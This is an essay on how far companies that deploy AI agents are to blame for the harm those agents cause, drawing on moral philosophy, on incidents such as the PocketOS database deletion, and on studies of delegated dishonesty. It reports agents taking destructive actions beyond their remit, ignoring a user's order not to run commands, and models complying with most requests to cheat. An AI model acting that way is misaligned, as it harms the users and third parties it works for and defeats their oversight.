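In *Moral Luck* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse about the death than a bystander. Joel Feinberg (1978) described a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into an empty cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker did nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for it.

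A buyer can be in a similar position to the hiker. Suppose a company gives its agent only the permissions it needs and tests it properly, but the agent still sends a customer's invoice to a stranger because of a hidden fault in the mail system. The company isn't to blame, but it should still help the customer because it chose to use the agent and saved money by doing so.

Two companies that give the same agent an administrator's login are equally careless, even if only one of them loses a database. If blame depends on how they acted, they deserve the same blame, although only one has damage to repair. In practice, people blame the unlucky company much more, partly because they never hear about the other one.

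Repair is also impossible if the victim can't find out whose agent did the damage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly configured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. The operator sees the traffic but not the account behind it. The paper proposes that an authority plant a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the lab to search its logs for that phrase. Until something like this exists, a buyer that wants to be able to make amends should make its agents identifiable.

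### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that a person deserves blame for harm only if she had some control over her actions and she knew, or should have known, what she was doing.

A buyer controls what access its agent gets, even though it doesn't control each step the agent takes afterward. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't steer, but we blame him for the crash because he kept driving when he knew he was tired.

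Knowledge is harder, because buyers often don't know what they have handed over. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when it is the person's own fault. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers punish people for not knowing laws they should know and could easily have learned. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. He meant well and didn't know the treatment was dangerous, but he should have known. Likewise, not knowing what a token allows doesn't excuse a buyer who could have found out in ten minutes.

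Some philosophers would excuse many more buyers than this. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that we can blame someone for acting in ignorance only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and that she is to blame for it only if she earlier knowingly failed to do something she should have done. A founder who never thought to check a token may not have knowingly failed to do anything. William FitzPatrick (2008) replies that she is still to blame if we could reasonably have expected her to check, given her abilities and opportunities.

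FitzPatrick's view is more convincing when applied to people who look after other people's property. We would blame a pharmacist who gave a patient the wrong drug because it never occurred to her to read the label. Zimmerman and Rosen's view would also benefit companies in which nobody asks questions. But their argument is a useful warning against judging with hindsight, because a check that seems obvious after an accident may not have seemed obvious before it.

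### The case against the buyer

The buyer chose the agent's access, or at least was able to limit it. The buyer also saves the money it would have spent on an employee or a reviewer, and it puts other people at risk without asking them. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that a person who imposes a much greater risk on others than they impose on him should pay for the resulting harm. A company whose agent can delete its customers' bookings imposes this kind of risk, because the customers can't do anything comparable to the company.

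The customers may benefit too, through lower prices or faster service, and nobody can ask permission for every small risk. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without their consent, but we accept this only from drivers who take reasonable care. A buyer that leaves an agent with unnecessary autonomy hasn't taken reasonable care. If the buyer has removed the unnecessary autonomy and the rest is worth its risks, even counting the harm to third parties, an accident is more like the lorry driver's.

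Buyers do not always choose the access that an agent uses to cause an accident. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the PocketOS accident partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. By the founder's account, though, nobody decided to give the agent the token it used. Leaving a token where an agent can find it is careless, but less blameworthy than giving the agent the token while fully aware of what it allows.

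### Could anyone have foreseen it?

A buyer may reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this defence in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, Matthias argued, the operator is responsible for using it as the manual directs, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as described. But a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither can predict or control. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either, so society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

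Today's agents don't quite fit this description, because a model usually doesn't retrain itself while a business is using it. They are still unpredictable, since their actions depend on the text and tool results they encounter. But in morality, as in law, a buyer can foresee the danger without predicting the exact action.

Before the PocketOS accident, Shapira and colleagues had published cases of agents running destructive commands and warned that an agent on a personal machine could by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. They judged that their agents could do well-defined tasks alone but couldn't reliably recognise when to hand a problem back to a person. A small firm can't be expected to read every research paper, but a buyer that relies on its agent to stop and ask should have some reason to think it will.

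Matthias's argument works better for accidents that happen after the buyer has taken reasonable precautions. An agent might, for example, combine several harmless permissions in a way that no competent reviewer would have thought of. Nobody may be to blame then, but the victims still need compensation, and the buyer can still owe it, as Feinberg's hiker does. Limiting what these machines can reach is an option Matthias leaves out when he presents a choice between giving them up and accepting the responsibility gap. It makes the gap smaller, because fewer unforeseeable actions can do serious damage.

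### What if the maker promised safety?

Another defence is that the buyer trusted the maker. Crane stresses that he was paying for the most expensive and capable model and using one of the most heavily marketed coding tools. He also points to the safeguards that Cursor advertised, including a planning mode that limited the agent to reading until a person gave approval.

This defence is good but limited. Businesses can't test every product they buy, and a buyer who reasonably believes a false assurance is less to blame for acting on it. Makers also choose the default settings, and a small firm is less to blame for a risky default than for a risky setting it chose itself.

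But trust is reasonable only if there isn't strong evidence against it. Crane lists earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards, including one in which the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He cites them to show that Cursor's safety claims were unreliable. At least some of these failures were public months before his accident, so they also gave customers a reason to be careful. Crane may have learned of them only afterwards, when he was looking for an explanation.

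A buyer can also rely on a maker's promise only for what it covers. Cursor's guardrails might have justified fewer approval prompts, but they did not justify leaving a production key in a file the agent could open, or going three months without a separate backup.

### Does it help that everyone does it?

A buyer might also point out that its competitors give agents the same access. This is relevant because people learn what is normal and safe from common practice. When a whole trade honestly believes a practice is harmless, a newcomer who follows it is hardly to blame.

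However, businesses don't believe this about agents with wide access. Most of the decision-makers in Okta's survey named over-privileged access as a concern. If most buyers worry about a practice but continue it, how common it is shows only that many of them are knowingly taking a risk. The law also doesn't automatically excuse a company's carelessness just because other companies in its industry are careless too.

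Competition can be a better excuse when a precaution is expensive. A company that would go bankrupt if it alone paid for careful review is less to blame for skipping it than a company that could easily afford it. But competition is a poor excuse for not limiting an agent's login, which may cost little and save the buyer money. It is also unfair to single out one company for something half its competitors do. The competitors that took the same risk and avoided an accident are also to blame, but that doesn't excuse the company that had one.

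### The employee who clicked "approve"

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest to the machine, even if that person had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, partly because a tank they used to judge the level stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but they were relying on misleading information in the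 control room, and the managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had started replacing the sensors. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice for when the automation stopped.

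In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said she had been streaming a television show, so she was probably partly to blame. Someone who did something wrong can therefore still be in a moral crumple zone, if she also takes blame that belongs to others.

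An approval prompt can put an employee in the same position. Elish discusses a 2015 Tesla proposal that drivers would "sign off" on a lane change by clicking the turn signal, which would have made them responsible for a manoeuvre the car had planned. Suppose a manufacturer's accounts clerk sees her 140th approval prompt of the day, for a script called "month-end cleanup". She clicks "approve", and the script deletes half the ledger. A company report that an employee authorised the deletion would be true but misleading. Somebody else gave the agent a login with permission to delete the ledger, and she couldn't tell from the prompt what the script would do. Her managers could also have known that she was likely to miss the danger, as Anthropic's paid testers usually did.

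The clerk would deserve more blame if the prompt had plainly read "delete all ledger entries since June", or if she had turned on bypass mode knowing that the company prohibited it. A fair judgment depends on what the prompt showed her, how long she had to read it, and whether she could refuse without getting into trouble. If she had no real chance to decide differently, the blame belongs mainly to the people who designed her job and chose the agent's access.

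Amazon's response to the Kiro outage resembles Elish's cases, because it blamed user error instead of the product. Public discussion of PocketOS blamed the agent, with headlines such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Blaming a "rogue" agent spares the employees, but it also distracts from the companies that could have prevented the accident.

The buyer itself could be the crumple zone, since it is often the nearest *company* and a lab would rather have the public discuss a customer's settings than its model. But a buyer usually has weeks to decide what an agent may access, while the pilots of Flight 447 had only minutes, so the comparison fits best when a small buyer had no safer option or when a supplier hid the danger. Elish studied how the American public and press assigned blame for a few well-known accidents, so her work can't establish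 how often operators or buyers take more than their share.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Managers often give agents a goal and leave the method open. This can be convenient if the best way to reach the goal is improper, because the manager never has to ask for anything improper. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can delegate like this.

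In the first study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, up to 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple program, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it. In a second study with 801 people, delegation was optional, and the results were very similar.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
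|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. The figure for the dial exaggerates the difference, though, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers that people or their programs reported, which avoids this problem, and the main findings held.

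They then let people write instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. In the dice task, participants were not significantly more likely to ask a model to cheat than to ask a person. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these instructions in the dice task and 60% in a task where people could under-report income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Warnings helped most when they explicitly prohibited the particular kind of cheating and came at the end of the user's instructions.

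These experiments tested deliberate dishonesty for small sums, not accidents. We can't learn from them how often agents delete databases or whether buyers who grant wide access are dishonest. The PocketOS agent did something its owner hadn't asked for, while the models in these experiments mostly did what people told them. Those models are also old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent whose owner tells it to keep customers from cancelling. The agent finds that messages that make customers feel guilty work, and it ends up harassing them. The owner didn't ask for harassment, but if he chose a vague goal so that he wouldn't have to know how the agent met it, his ignorance is culpable and a reason to blame him more. A company that replaces an employee with an agent may also lose someone who would have refused an improper request, so its managers have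 to be more careful about what they ask for.

### PocketOS and a large bank

PocketOS had enough control to deserve some blame, because it could have kept the production key off the computer where the agent worked. It is harder to judge whether PocketOS knew enough about the risk. Crane writes that if he had known a token made for managing web addresses could also delete production data, "we would never have stored it". He says Railway gave no warning when he created the token.

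He could probably have found out without much trouble. For The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a writer who doesn't use Railway created a token. There was no prominent warning, but there was also no option to limit what the token could do, which was itself a clue. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread begun by sungkhum, another customer called the scope of the tokens "pretty dangerous", and someone commented that users should be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. But they were all writing after the accident, when everyone knew what to look for.

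PocketOS's approach to backups is harder to excuse. Railway's documentation disclosed that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane complains that this was "buried". He also says that some of his customers can't operate without his software. A company in that position should keep a recent copy somewhere else, whether or not it uses AI, because an employee could delete the same data by mistake. PocketOS seems to deserve moderate blame for how it handled the key and the backups, and much less for the agent's decision to delete a volume. This judgement depends largely on Crane's account.

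Now imagine a bank with a large security team. In March, the team warns managers in writing that a new customer-service agent runs on an administrator's account and could delete payment instructions. The managers postpone the repair until autumn so that they can launch in April. In May, the agent deletes the standing payments of 20,000 customers, some of whom miss their rent. The bank restores the payments in two days and covers every fee and loss.

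| | PocketOS | The invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A small software company | A security team that reviews agents |
| Warnings | General ones, in documentation and news | A written warning about this account |
| Source of the access | A token the agent found | An account that managers approved |
| People exposed | Rental firms and their customers | 20,000 account holders |
| Repair | Data back that weekend, some losses remain | Full compensation |
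| Blame | Moderate | High |

The bank is much more to blame, even though it did more to repair the harm. Its managers knew about the danger and exposed other people to it so that they could launch sooner. Even if they hadn't read the warning, the bank would still be to blame, because an organisation with a security team is responsible for getting the team's findings to the people who decide.

Even without the written warning, the bank would have little excuse for not knowing the risks. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in or with large companies, and the dangers they report include irreversible database deletion and agents that inherit their creators' access. In their survey of 370 executives involved in governing AI, 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block an agent's policy violations as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for a company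 that sells governance software, but their results still suggest what specialists in a large company are likely to know.

The bank would deserve little or no blame if it had instead limited the account's permissions, tested the agent and kept separate backups, and a hidden fault in a supplier's software had caused the same deletion. It would still owe its customers the same repair.

A small buyer deserves less blame than the bank for failing to understand a complicated system, but being small isn't a complete excuse. An accident at a two-person company that handles medical records can hurt patients as badly as one at a hospital. A buyer that lacks the resources to find out what its agent can reach should keep the agent away from such records. It can take more risk with its own draft advertisements, because hardly anyone else would suffer if the agent deleted them.

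Blaming the buyer doesn't mean blaming the maker less. When a court divides damages, the shares have to add up to 100%, but blame isn't a fixed amount. If one engineer leaves a gas valve open and another switches off the alarm, the second engineer's carelessness doesn't make the first any less careless. A maker's false promise can reduce the buyer's blame, because it affects what the buyer could reasonably believe, but it also increases the maker's blame.

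Railway, for example, was promoting a way to connect agents to its systems the day before Crane's data disappeared, according to Crane. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that most of the company's protections were in the parts of the product that people click through, while agents tend to use the API. Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's post as accepting some of the blame. PocketOS shouldn't have left the key in that file, but customers often make mistakes like this, and Railway could have protected them with the delay it added after the accident.

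## Is the buyer responsible for the race toward more autonomous systems?

A company that buys the most capable agent on the market rewards the lab that released it and gives other labs a reason to release something more autonomous. If the labs take dangerous risks to stay ahead of each other, their customers have helped pay for them. On this view, even a careful buyer shares some responsibility. A manufacturer may give its invoice agent narrow credentials and never have an accident, but the lab can use the manufacturer's fees to train models like those that broke into Hugging Face.

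Business customers together almost certainly lead labs to release agents sooner, but any one customer's contribution is hard to see. According to figures from the payments company Ramp, cited in the newsletter Big Technology, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. If one of those businesses had bought nothing, the labs would probably have released the same products on the same days. Philosophers use the term "inefficacy objection" for the argument that one purchase changes nothing in a large market, so the buyer isn't responsible for what the market does.

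### Twenty minutes

Suppose a bank spends $5 million a year with a lab that earns $65 billion, which is close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The bank supplies one dollar in every 13,000. Suppose also that the lab released its latest agent 180 days sooner than it would have with no customers at all. Nobody has measured this effect, so the 180 days are only an assumption. If every dollar counts equally, the bank's part is

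180 days ÷ 13,000 ≈ 20 minutes.

The 20 minutes is an average, since labs don't reschedule a release for each customer. They are more likely to react in steps, for example by starting a training run three months earlier once revenue passes a certain level. Most customers would then make no difference, but the one whose payment takes the lab past that level would bring the training run forward by three months.

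Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that even a small chance of a large effect can make a purchase wrong. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A shopper who buys one chicken makes a difference only if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more. On average, her purchase adds one chicken, so Kagan thinks she should judge it as if it made one chicken suffer.

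If the 180 days depend on the lab's revenue reaching one particular level, the bank will almost certainly change nothing, but by the same reasoning it has a 1 in 13,000 chance of bringing the release forward by the full 180 days. Multiplying the chance by the effect again gives 20 minutes.

Kagan wouldn't accept the 20 minutes merely because it is the bank's share. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, but four of them would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives, but any one of them could have gone to save someone else instead without costing a life. So the 20 minutes matter only if the bank has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of changing the outcome.

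Whether 20 minutes is a lot depends on how an earlier release affects everyone. Suppose releasing the agent 180 days sooner causes $10 billion in expected harm because the lab has less time for testing. The bank's 20 minutes would then cause about $770,000 of expected harm, or 15% of what it spends. But society also gets the agent's benefits 180 days sooner. If getting them sooner is worth more than $10 billion, the bank's purchase does more good than harm.

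### Slack between the sale and the release

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that we usually know too much about a market to accept Kagan's odds. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each customer seems to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more T-shirts to be printed. The true chance is much smaller, because sales have never come near 18,000.

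Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Shops sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a tiny change in price hardly affects their herds. One shopper's decision almost never has an effect that reaches the farm.

AI labs have slack too. Anthropic can spend money from investors as well as customers, and it has committed to much of its computing in advance. If the invented lab grows by 47% in a quarter, as Anthropic did, it adds $5 million of yearly revenue about every half hour. The lab's release dates also depend on when training finishes, the results of safety tests and what its rivals do. If its revenue is far above what it needs for the next training run, the bank's chance of changing anything is much lower than 1 in 13,000.

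The assumed 180 days also exaggerate the bank's effect if the lab's first customers matter more than its last, because the bank controls only its own $5 million and the lab would have other customers anyway. If losing a tenth of its revenue would delay the lab by only three days, each $5 million in that tenth accounts for a little over three minutes of the delay.

However, slack doesn't necessarily make the effect negligible. In *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, Norcross points out that even a twentieth of the average effect could be serious. A factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks, so a twentieth of its life is still two days of suffering in exchange for one person's pleasure in eating it. He also thinks companies leave less slack as they get better at tracking customers. Labs that charge by usage can see demand change almost at once, though they may not change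 a release date because of it.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) make a more general reply in *Counting Your Chickens*. They cite an estimate that farms raise about 760,000 more chickens when people eat a million more. The expected effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual expected effects, so these can't all be negligible. The signal from a single purchase may get lost before it reaches the farm, but if only one in ten got through, a million purchases would also lose nine tenths of their effect, and the market data suggest that they don't.

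Their other argument is that a shopper's uncertainty brings her expected effect back towards the average, even if farms change production only in large jumps. She can't know whether Americans are about to eat 9.601 or 9.602 billion chickens this year, so she can't know how close the next jump is. The argument fails in Richard's case because his customers know both his rule and his usual sales.

Labs are less like Richard than they may seem. There are only a few of them, so one lab's plans matter much more than one supermarket's. Outsiders don't know how much revenue would make a lab start a training run sooner, and a lab that grows this fast can't predict its own revenue to within $5 million. The bank therefore can't assume it is safely far from a threshold. However, no one has data on how release dates respond to revenue, whereas Isaacs and colleagues could start from data on how chicken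 production responds to demand.

| If the bank's effect is | Release comes forward by | Expected harm, if 180 days cause $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The full average | 20 minutes | $770,000 |
| A twentieth of it | 1 minute | $38,000 |
| A hundredth of it | 12 seconds | $7,700 |

If the last row is right, even a modest benefit from the agent would justify the bank's purchase. If the first is right, the bank needs a good reason to spend the money. The inefficacy objection therefore makes the bank's responsibility smaller and much less certain, but doesn't remove it.

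Budolfson also thinks the objection weakens the idea that people "vote with their dollars". If buying a chicken doesn't change a farm's revenue, the shopper hasn't supported the farm. This argument is much less convincing for the bank, because there is no supermarket between it and the lab. The lab receives the bank's $5 million, less a commission if the sale goes through a cloud company. The bank has clearly benefited the lab, even if its purchase doesn't change the release date.

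### Taking part without making a difference

Some philosophers think we can share responsibility for a collective harm even if we made no difference to it. The best-known version of this view is Christopher Kutz's. In *Complicity* (2000), he holds that someone who intentionally participates in a wrong others do, or a harm they cause, is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates this with the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. A person who took part may not have affected the number of dead, but we would think badly of him if he said he therefore didn't care what had happened.

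Kutz bases complicity on what people intend. If you bring wine to a picnic and I bring cheese, we are both trying to have a picnic, and either of us can say "we did it". Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, describes two of Kutz's harder cases. An engineer designs control modules for a company that he has reason to believe also uses them in land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research that the Defense Department pays for and probably wants for weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz thinks her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. He considers both Miriam and the engineer complicit.

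An ordinary purchase probably doesn't make the buyer responsible for the race. The manufacturer wants its invoices reconciled and need not intend to help one lab beat another. It is only a customer, unlike the engineer and Miriam, who work inside the projects they have doubts about. But if the manufacturer lent the lab its staff and records to develop an agent that pays suppliers without supervision, it would be intentionally helping to build a more autonomous system.

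Pauer-Studer objects that people can describe their intentions in whatever way excuses them, and that some can believe their own excuses. She would ask whether a person's account of their job is consistent with the aims and rules of the organisation they work in. This test makes it harder for the engineer to say that he only designs modules, but it doesn't obviously apply to a customer, who has no job at the lab.

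Lawson (2013) would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who *knowingly* participate in a collective harm. This could include many ordinary buyers, since Anthropic itself warns investors that AI may pose existential risks. The wider principle would cover even someone with a $20 subscription who has read the news, so it needs to be combined with some account of how much each customer's participation matters.

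### Helping

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that Kutz's view assumes what it is supposed to explain. In an example she takes from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, which he won't notice. Kutz can say that you should add your pint because you would be doing your part. But if the pint is useless, it is unclear why adding it is your part. And if doing your part only means showing concern, you could do it by holding up a banner and keeping the water.

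Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring something about even if it doesn't make a difference by itself. But she emphasises that not everything that contributes helps (Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). Suppose walkers are using a vending machine that gives no change to buy $4 granola bars for two starving hikers. An extra quarter that isn't enough for another bar adds to the money in the machine but doesn't help the hikers.

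On this view, an ordinary purchase could count as helping the race. Nefsky thinks we have more reason to act when the outcome is still open. The pace of AI development is open, since labs changed their plans several times in 2026. A lab with large computing bills also needs its customers' money. The bank's $5 million would be more like the extra quarter if the lab already had more money than it could usefully spend, for instance because it couldn't get more chips.

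But the same $5 million also helps the lab pay for safety research and useful products. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, doubts that helping gives us a reason to act when it makes no difference. A bank could accept that it has helped the race and still ask what it would achieve by stopping. Nefsky gives the bank a reason to think about its purchase, but no way to weigh that reason against the agent's benefits.

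### Buying an agent and asking for fewer limits

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) is more useful for comparing buyers, because it treats complicity as a matter of degree. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, people are complicit only if they do something that at least potentially contributes to someone else's wrongdoing. Those who merely condone a wrong, or keep company with wrongdoers, may behave badly without being complicit. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* lists four measures of how complicit a contributor is: how essential the contribution was, how central it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it. How much the contributor knew and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose also matter, though she can deserve blame without sharing it.

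By these measures, buying an agent is very different from pressing a lab to remove the agent's limits. For example, one bank might buy a standard agent, while another refuses to sign a $5 million contract unless the lab lets the agent send payments without approval or an automated check.

| | Buys the standard agent | Insists on fewer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | No, the lab has thousands of other customers | Perhaps, if the lab wouldn't have removed the limit otherwise |
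| Central | Supplies money that the lab can spend on anything | Asks for the dangerous feature itself |
| Close | Many decisions lie between the payment and the next release | The lab changes the product in response |
| Reversible | The bank can stop paying | The lab can restore the limit, but other customers may already rely on the change |
| Knowledge | General warnings about AI | Probably knows why the limit exists |
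| Shared purpose | Wants its work done | Wants a less restricted agent |

The inefficacy objection is also much weaker for the second bank. Its $5 million is a tiny part of the lab's revenue, but its request could be the reason the lab builds the feature, which the lab may then offer to everyone. Asking for a private exception affects fewer people than asking for a new default.

Buyers who ask for fewer interruptions may still want to keep the limits on what an agent can do. Nuro, for example, wanted fewer prompts but wouldn't let its engineers skip permissions altogether. A buyer that asks for an isolated environment in which the agent needs few approvals may even make the lab's product safer for other customers.

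Complicity also requires that the lab does something wrong, or at least causes harm. If a lab tests its autonomous agent thoroughly and the benefits justify the remaining risk, releasing it isn't wrong, and the lab's customers aren't complicit in any wrongdoing. There is little evidence that labs have cut safety work short to satisfy buyers, so it is hard to show that the ordinary buyer is complicit, even if its money helps the lab. A buyer is more complicit if it knows that a lab is ignoring its own safety tests and pays for the product anyway.

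### The case for the buyer

Buyers benefit from agents. Big Technology reports that engineers at the internet company Cloudflare used Codex to rebuild a product in three days for $1,100 in usage fees. The Brazilian bank Itaú's AI legal system, built on more than 90 million documents, processes millions of tasks a month. Savings like these can lead to lower prices or faster service for people who never bought an agent.

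Not every buyer can use this defence. Big Technology cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 13% of chief information officers thought their organisations had got significant or transformational value from AI, and 51% expected it to make their technology more expensive overall. A hospital that uses an agent to shorten its waiting list has a better excuse for supporting the race than a company that bought one because its competitors did.

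A buyer may also say that its rivals will buy agents anyway. Nefsky discusses a similar excuse in Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who has doubts about a job in chemical weapons research. If George turns it down, someone with fewer scruples will take it. Many people still think George has a strong reason to refuse, even though refusing won't make the weapons any less dangerous.

The bank's situation differs somewhat from George's. George's refusal makes room for a replacement because there is only one job. A rival that wants an agent can usually buy one whether or not the bank does, so the rival's purchase doesn't replace the bank's $5 million. The bank would be more like George if the lab had a waiting list because it was short of computers. If the bank then left, the lab could serve another customer and might lose nothing. The chicken market works a little like this. When new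 customers push up the price, others buy less, which is one reason a million extra purchases lead to only about 760,000 extra chickens.

The buyer's best defence may be that labs and governments have far more control over the race. A lab chooses what to build, how long to test it and when to release it. OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and no $5 million customer could have made that decision for it. A government can apply the same rule to every lab, so that careful labs don't lose customers to less careful ones. Buyers acting separately can't do this, and we can't expect a manufacturer that buys agents to know which training run is unsafe when the lab itself may not know.

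Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people have a duty to contribute to a collective result only if the result is likely enough and they can make it sufficiently more likely. By this standard, a single company probably has no duty to boycott the labs. In Ramp's figures, 55.9% of businesses already pay for AI, so a boycott large enough to slow the race looks unlikely. A boycott by only the most careful companies could also make things worse, because labs would then design their products for customers who care less about safety.

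Careful buyers who stay in the market can reward safer products. In Okta's survey, 17% of decision-makers called controls on agents a significant requirement at renewal, and another 59% said such controls would have a strong positive influence. Some respondents may overstate how much they value security, but a supplier that believed even half of them would have a financial reason to offer narrow permissions.

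### Terms that buyers can ask for

A buyer has the most influence just before it signs or renews a contract. It can require the controls that Singapore's framework recommends, such as narrowly scoped keys, and also require a way to undo deletions. These terms mainly protect the buyer and its customers, but a supplier that builds the features for one buyer can offer them to all its buyers.

To affect the race itself, a buyer has to set terms for how the lab develops and releases its models. For example, it could require the lab to have an independent organisation test each new model before the buyer receives it, and to disclose the results. It could also pay the same price whether it keeps an older model for six months or moves to the new one, so that the lab earns nothing extra by hurrying. A lab would probably refuse to let one customer delay a release for everyone, but it might let that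 customer switch to the new model later.

Default settings may matter more than contract terms, because they also apply to people who never negotiate. Anthropic gave its Enterprise customers extra time to review auto mode but changed the default for small teams immediately. Large customers could ask labs to give everyone the same notice, or to require approval by default before an agent sends money or deletes a live database. They would gain little from this, since their administrators can choose their own settings. But asking would take them very little effort, and small firms can't get a lab to change its defaults.

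Reporting accidents would also help. Without public figures on how often agents cause damage, labs can compete on benchmark scores much more easily than on safety records. A contract could require the supplier to tell its customers about serious incidents within three days, including incidents in its own tests. In return, the buyer could report its own accidents and near misses, along with how many tasks its agents performed and what permissions they had. Companies dislike publishing their mistakes, so they might prefer to report to an industry body that removes their names.

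Buyers have much more influence together. Two hundred banks that each spend $5 million supply $1 billion, or 1.5% of the hypothetical lab's revenue. That is four or five days' growth for a lab that grows 47% in a quarter, so the money alone might not persuade it. But if all 200 ask for the same terms, the lab can meet them with one product change, whereas it could easily postpone 200 separate requests. Okta found that 95% of respondents would feel more confident about deploying AI if there were a standard way to approve, limit and revoke an agent's access. Its question was about a protocol that it promotes, but buyers could demand any open standard that does this.

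Companies that agree on purchasing terms with their competitors risk breaching competition law. A trade association could avoid much of this risk by publishing a standard that each member is free to adopt. Such a standard also meets Hindriks's conditions better than a boycott does, since each company gives up very little and the standard can be useful even if only some suppliers accept it.

### Would the buyer really leave?

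A lab has less reason to accept a buyer's terms if it knows the buyer can't leave. The lack of long-term contracts among Anthropic's largest customers suggests that leaving is easy. But *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October VentureBeat survey in which most companies that had changed models found it hard work.

In a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, about 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the system. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back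 to the original model.

Engineers write their instructions, tools and tests for one model, and another model may respond to them differently. Companies that have trained a model further on their own examples lose that work when they switch to another. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that the company now does less of this training, partly because it has to start again with each new model.

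These figures don't show exactly how hard it is to leave a lab. VentureBeat didn't ask why companies changed models, and some may have moved to a newer model from the same lab. The survey also has no figures for companies that never tried to change. Some of them may have stayed because changing looked too difficult. If so, leaving is harder than the survey suggests.

A large buyer can credibly threaten to switch models even if switching takes weeks of work. If four engineers spend six weeks on the change and each costs $4,000 a week, the bank pays $96,000, or about 2% of its $5 million contract. It might well pay that to get an agent with better controls, though it also has to consider that the new model might perform worse. A small firm that pays the lab $1,000 a month is in a weaker position. Even three weeks of one engineer's work would cost it $12,000, as much as it pays the lab in a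 year, and losing the firm as a customer would hardly affect the lab.

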